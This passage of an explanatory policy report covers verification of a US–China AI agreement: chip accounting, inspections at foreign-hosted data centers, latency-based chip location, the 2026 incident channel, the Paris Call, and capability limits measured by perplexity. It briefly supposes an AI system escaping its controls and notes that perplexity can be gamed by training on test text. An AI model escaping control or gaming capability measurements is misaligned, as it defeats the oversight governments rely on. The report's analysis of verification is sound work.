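American officials also remember a long history of Chinese hacking. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission on China, described attacks on the government and defense contractors more than twenty years ago, followed by the theft of technology companies' secrets in 2009. Lohn recalled hopes, including after a meeting between Presidents Obama and Xi, that China might stop hacking for commercial gain, but hears less optimism now. Companies are unlikely to accept that inspectors would add little risk if hackers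 can already get in, because monitoring equipment might sit inside a network that the hackers have not reached.

Setting the same threshold for both countries would also require the one with more chips to give up more secrecy. Under the earlier assumptions, each could leave only about 7,900 chips unexplained over a year without allowing a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations. That would be 0.8% of the total for a country with a million such chips and 0.08% for a country with ten million.

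Daley thinks the state that is behind has more reason than the leader to want warning of its rival's progress. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a stronger agreement if its limits keep China permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A duty to declare training runs would not lock in either country's position, but the declarations would keep showing both governments who was ahead.

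The Soviet Union and the United States could trade access to roughly comparable arsenals. The United States and China would be trading different kinds of secrets, since the United States would risk exposing more of its technology and China would risk losing more of its ability to hide what it has. Such a trade is possible, but either government would find it harder to show its own public that the exchange was fair.

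The United States and China also have little experience of working together on inspections. China accepts inspectors from the IAEA and OPCW but has never had a treaty like INF that let American officers inspect its missile bases. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who expect Beijing to use AI talks mainly to complain about export controls. The two governments' only earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, produced no meaningful progress, and Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation.

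Prospects for arms control in general are also poor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, a few months after New START expired. It describes a return to superpower-style treaties as unlikely, but cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons as more promising, where concern about AI has already led to modest progress.

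### States that host foreign-owned data centers

An agreement between Washington and Beijing might also require access to data centers in other countries. For instance, Chinese monitors might want to visit an American-owned site in the Gulf, and the company, the host government and the American government would all have to consent. The INF Treaty raised a similar problem because some American missiles were in Western Europe, and the host countries had to let Soviet inspectors in.

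Some of these states already accept outside supervision of their computing. Alvarez & Marsal, the consulting firm behind *Verifying The Stack* (2026), is the US-approved outside security consultant for part of Shaheen III, a supercomputer at a Saudi university. Its staff also helped design a controlled computing environment for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, while working for another firm. Alvarez & Marsal discloses these roles and recommends making such oversight a regular part of exporting AI systems, which would benefit its business.

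The Saudi case shows that a state may accept foreign supervision in return for chips. It is weaker evidence that such a state would admit Chinese inspectors, because the supervision exists partly to keep America's adversaries away from the chips.

Exporting countries can use less intrusive checks for simpler questions, such as where a chip is. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls on-site inspections effective but costly, and recommends them for high-risk exports. A video tour is cheaper, but the host could stage it or fake it with AI. Another method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server. This reveals the chip's approximate location but not what it is computing.

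The host state may have few secrets of its own in a foreign company's building, which makes it easier to agree to visits. But it wants to keep the company as a customer, and it may worry about its own safety. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has good reason not to let visitors record which parts of a site lack a backup, because Iranian drones have already damaged data centers there.

### What governments and companies disclosed in 2026

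The American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, and China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result. Washington had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to continue talking and had proposed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. By November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) described both a formal dialogue and an emergency channel as moving forward.

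A notification could still be sensitive. If one government warned another that an AI system had escaped its controls, the warning would reveal a security failure and perhaps some of the system's abilities. But the reporting government would choose what to say, and when there was no incident, it would not have to report anything about its chips.

Six countries and ten companies made broader promises when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

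At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one.

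On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, for example by training the model on the test text. Outsiders could prevent this by keeping the text secret and testing the model themselves, but companies are afraid to give them the access they would need to test an unreleased model.

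| Step | What others learn | What nobody outside has to check |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Incidents a government decides to report | Chips, training runs and unreported incidents |
| Paris Call | Alerts about serious incidents, and some test results | Anything the signer considers inappropriate to test |
| OpenAI's proposal | How capable a model is, and evidence for its safeguards, if developers agree | How much computing went into the model |
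| Anthropic's figures | How well its models predict text | The figures themselves, and any models Anthropic leaves out |

A figure for a model's ability can reveal more than a declaration under Daley's reference case, which would give the size of a training run but not how good the resulting model was. The companies were therefore willing to discuss some valuable information, but they kept control over when to release it, and Anthropic's publication did not give any foreign official access to the company's computers. Scientific advisers warned in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

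Even limited outside access has proved difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. The public could already use these models, so the tests would have exposed much less than a data center inspection. The companies may have had reasons besides secrecy for not completing the deal, but their failure to do so is not an encouraging sign for access by a foreign rival.

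Domestic audits would be an easier next step. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain AI development in ways that independent auditors can check. A company that would never show its records to a Chinese official might show them to an American auditor it could sue. The Chinese government would then have to decide whether to believe the auditor.

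### Testing the methods together

American and Chinese experts could work on that problem before their governments agree to any inspections. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint research might reveal sensitive information or help a rival build dangerous systems, and finds that verification is one of the more suitable subjects.

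In their joint Chinese and Western paper, Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The approaches differ in what they put at risk, since a mathematical proof can hide the data behind it, whereas a person who oversees a laboratory's work has to see some of that work. Shih and colleagues want researchers to develop methods that both countries trust. They also expect public authorities and industry, which know what information they must keep secret, to join the search for acceptable arrangements.

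There is a precedent for starting this work early. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Panda also proposes an exchange between verification experts. The experts could begin with a model whose weights are already public, so neither country would risk a secret before knowing how much the equipment leaked.
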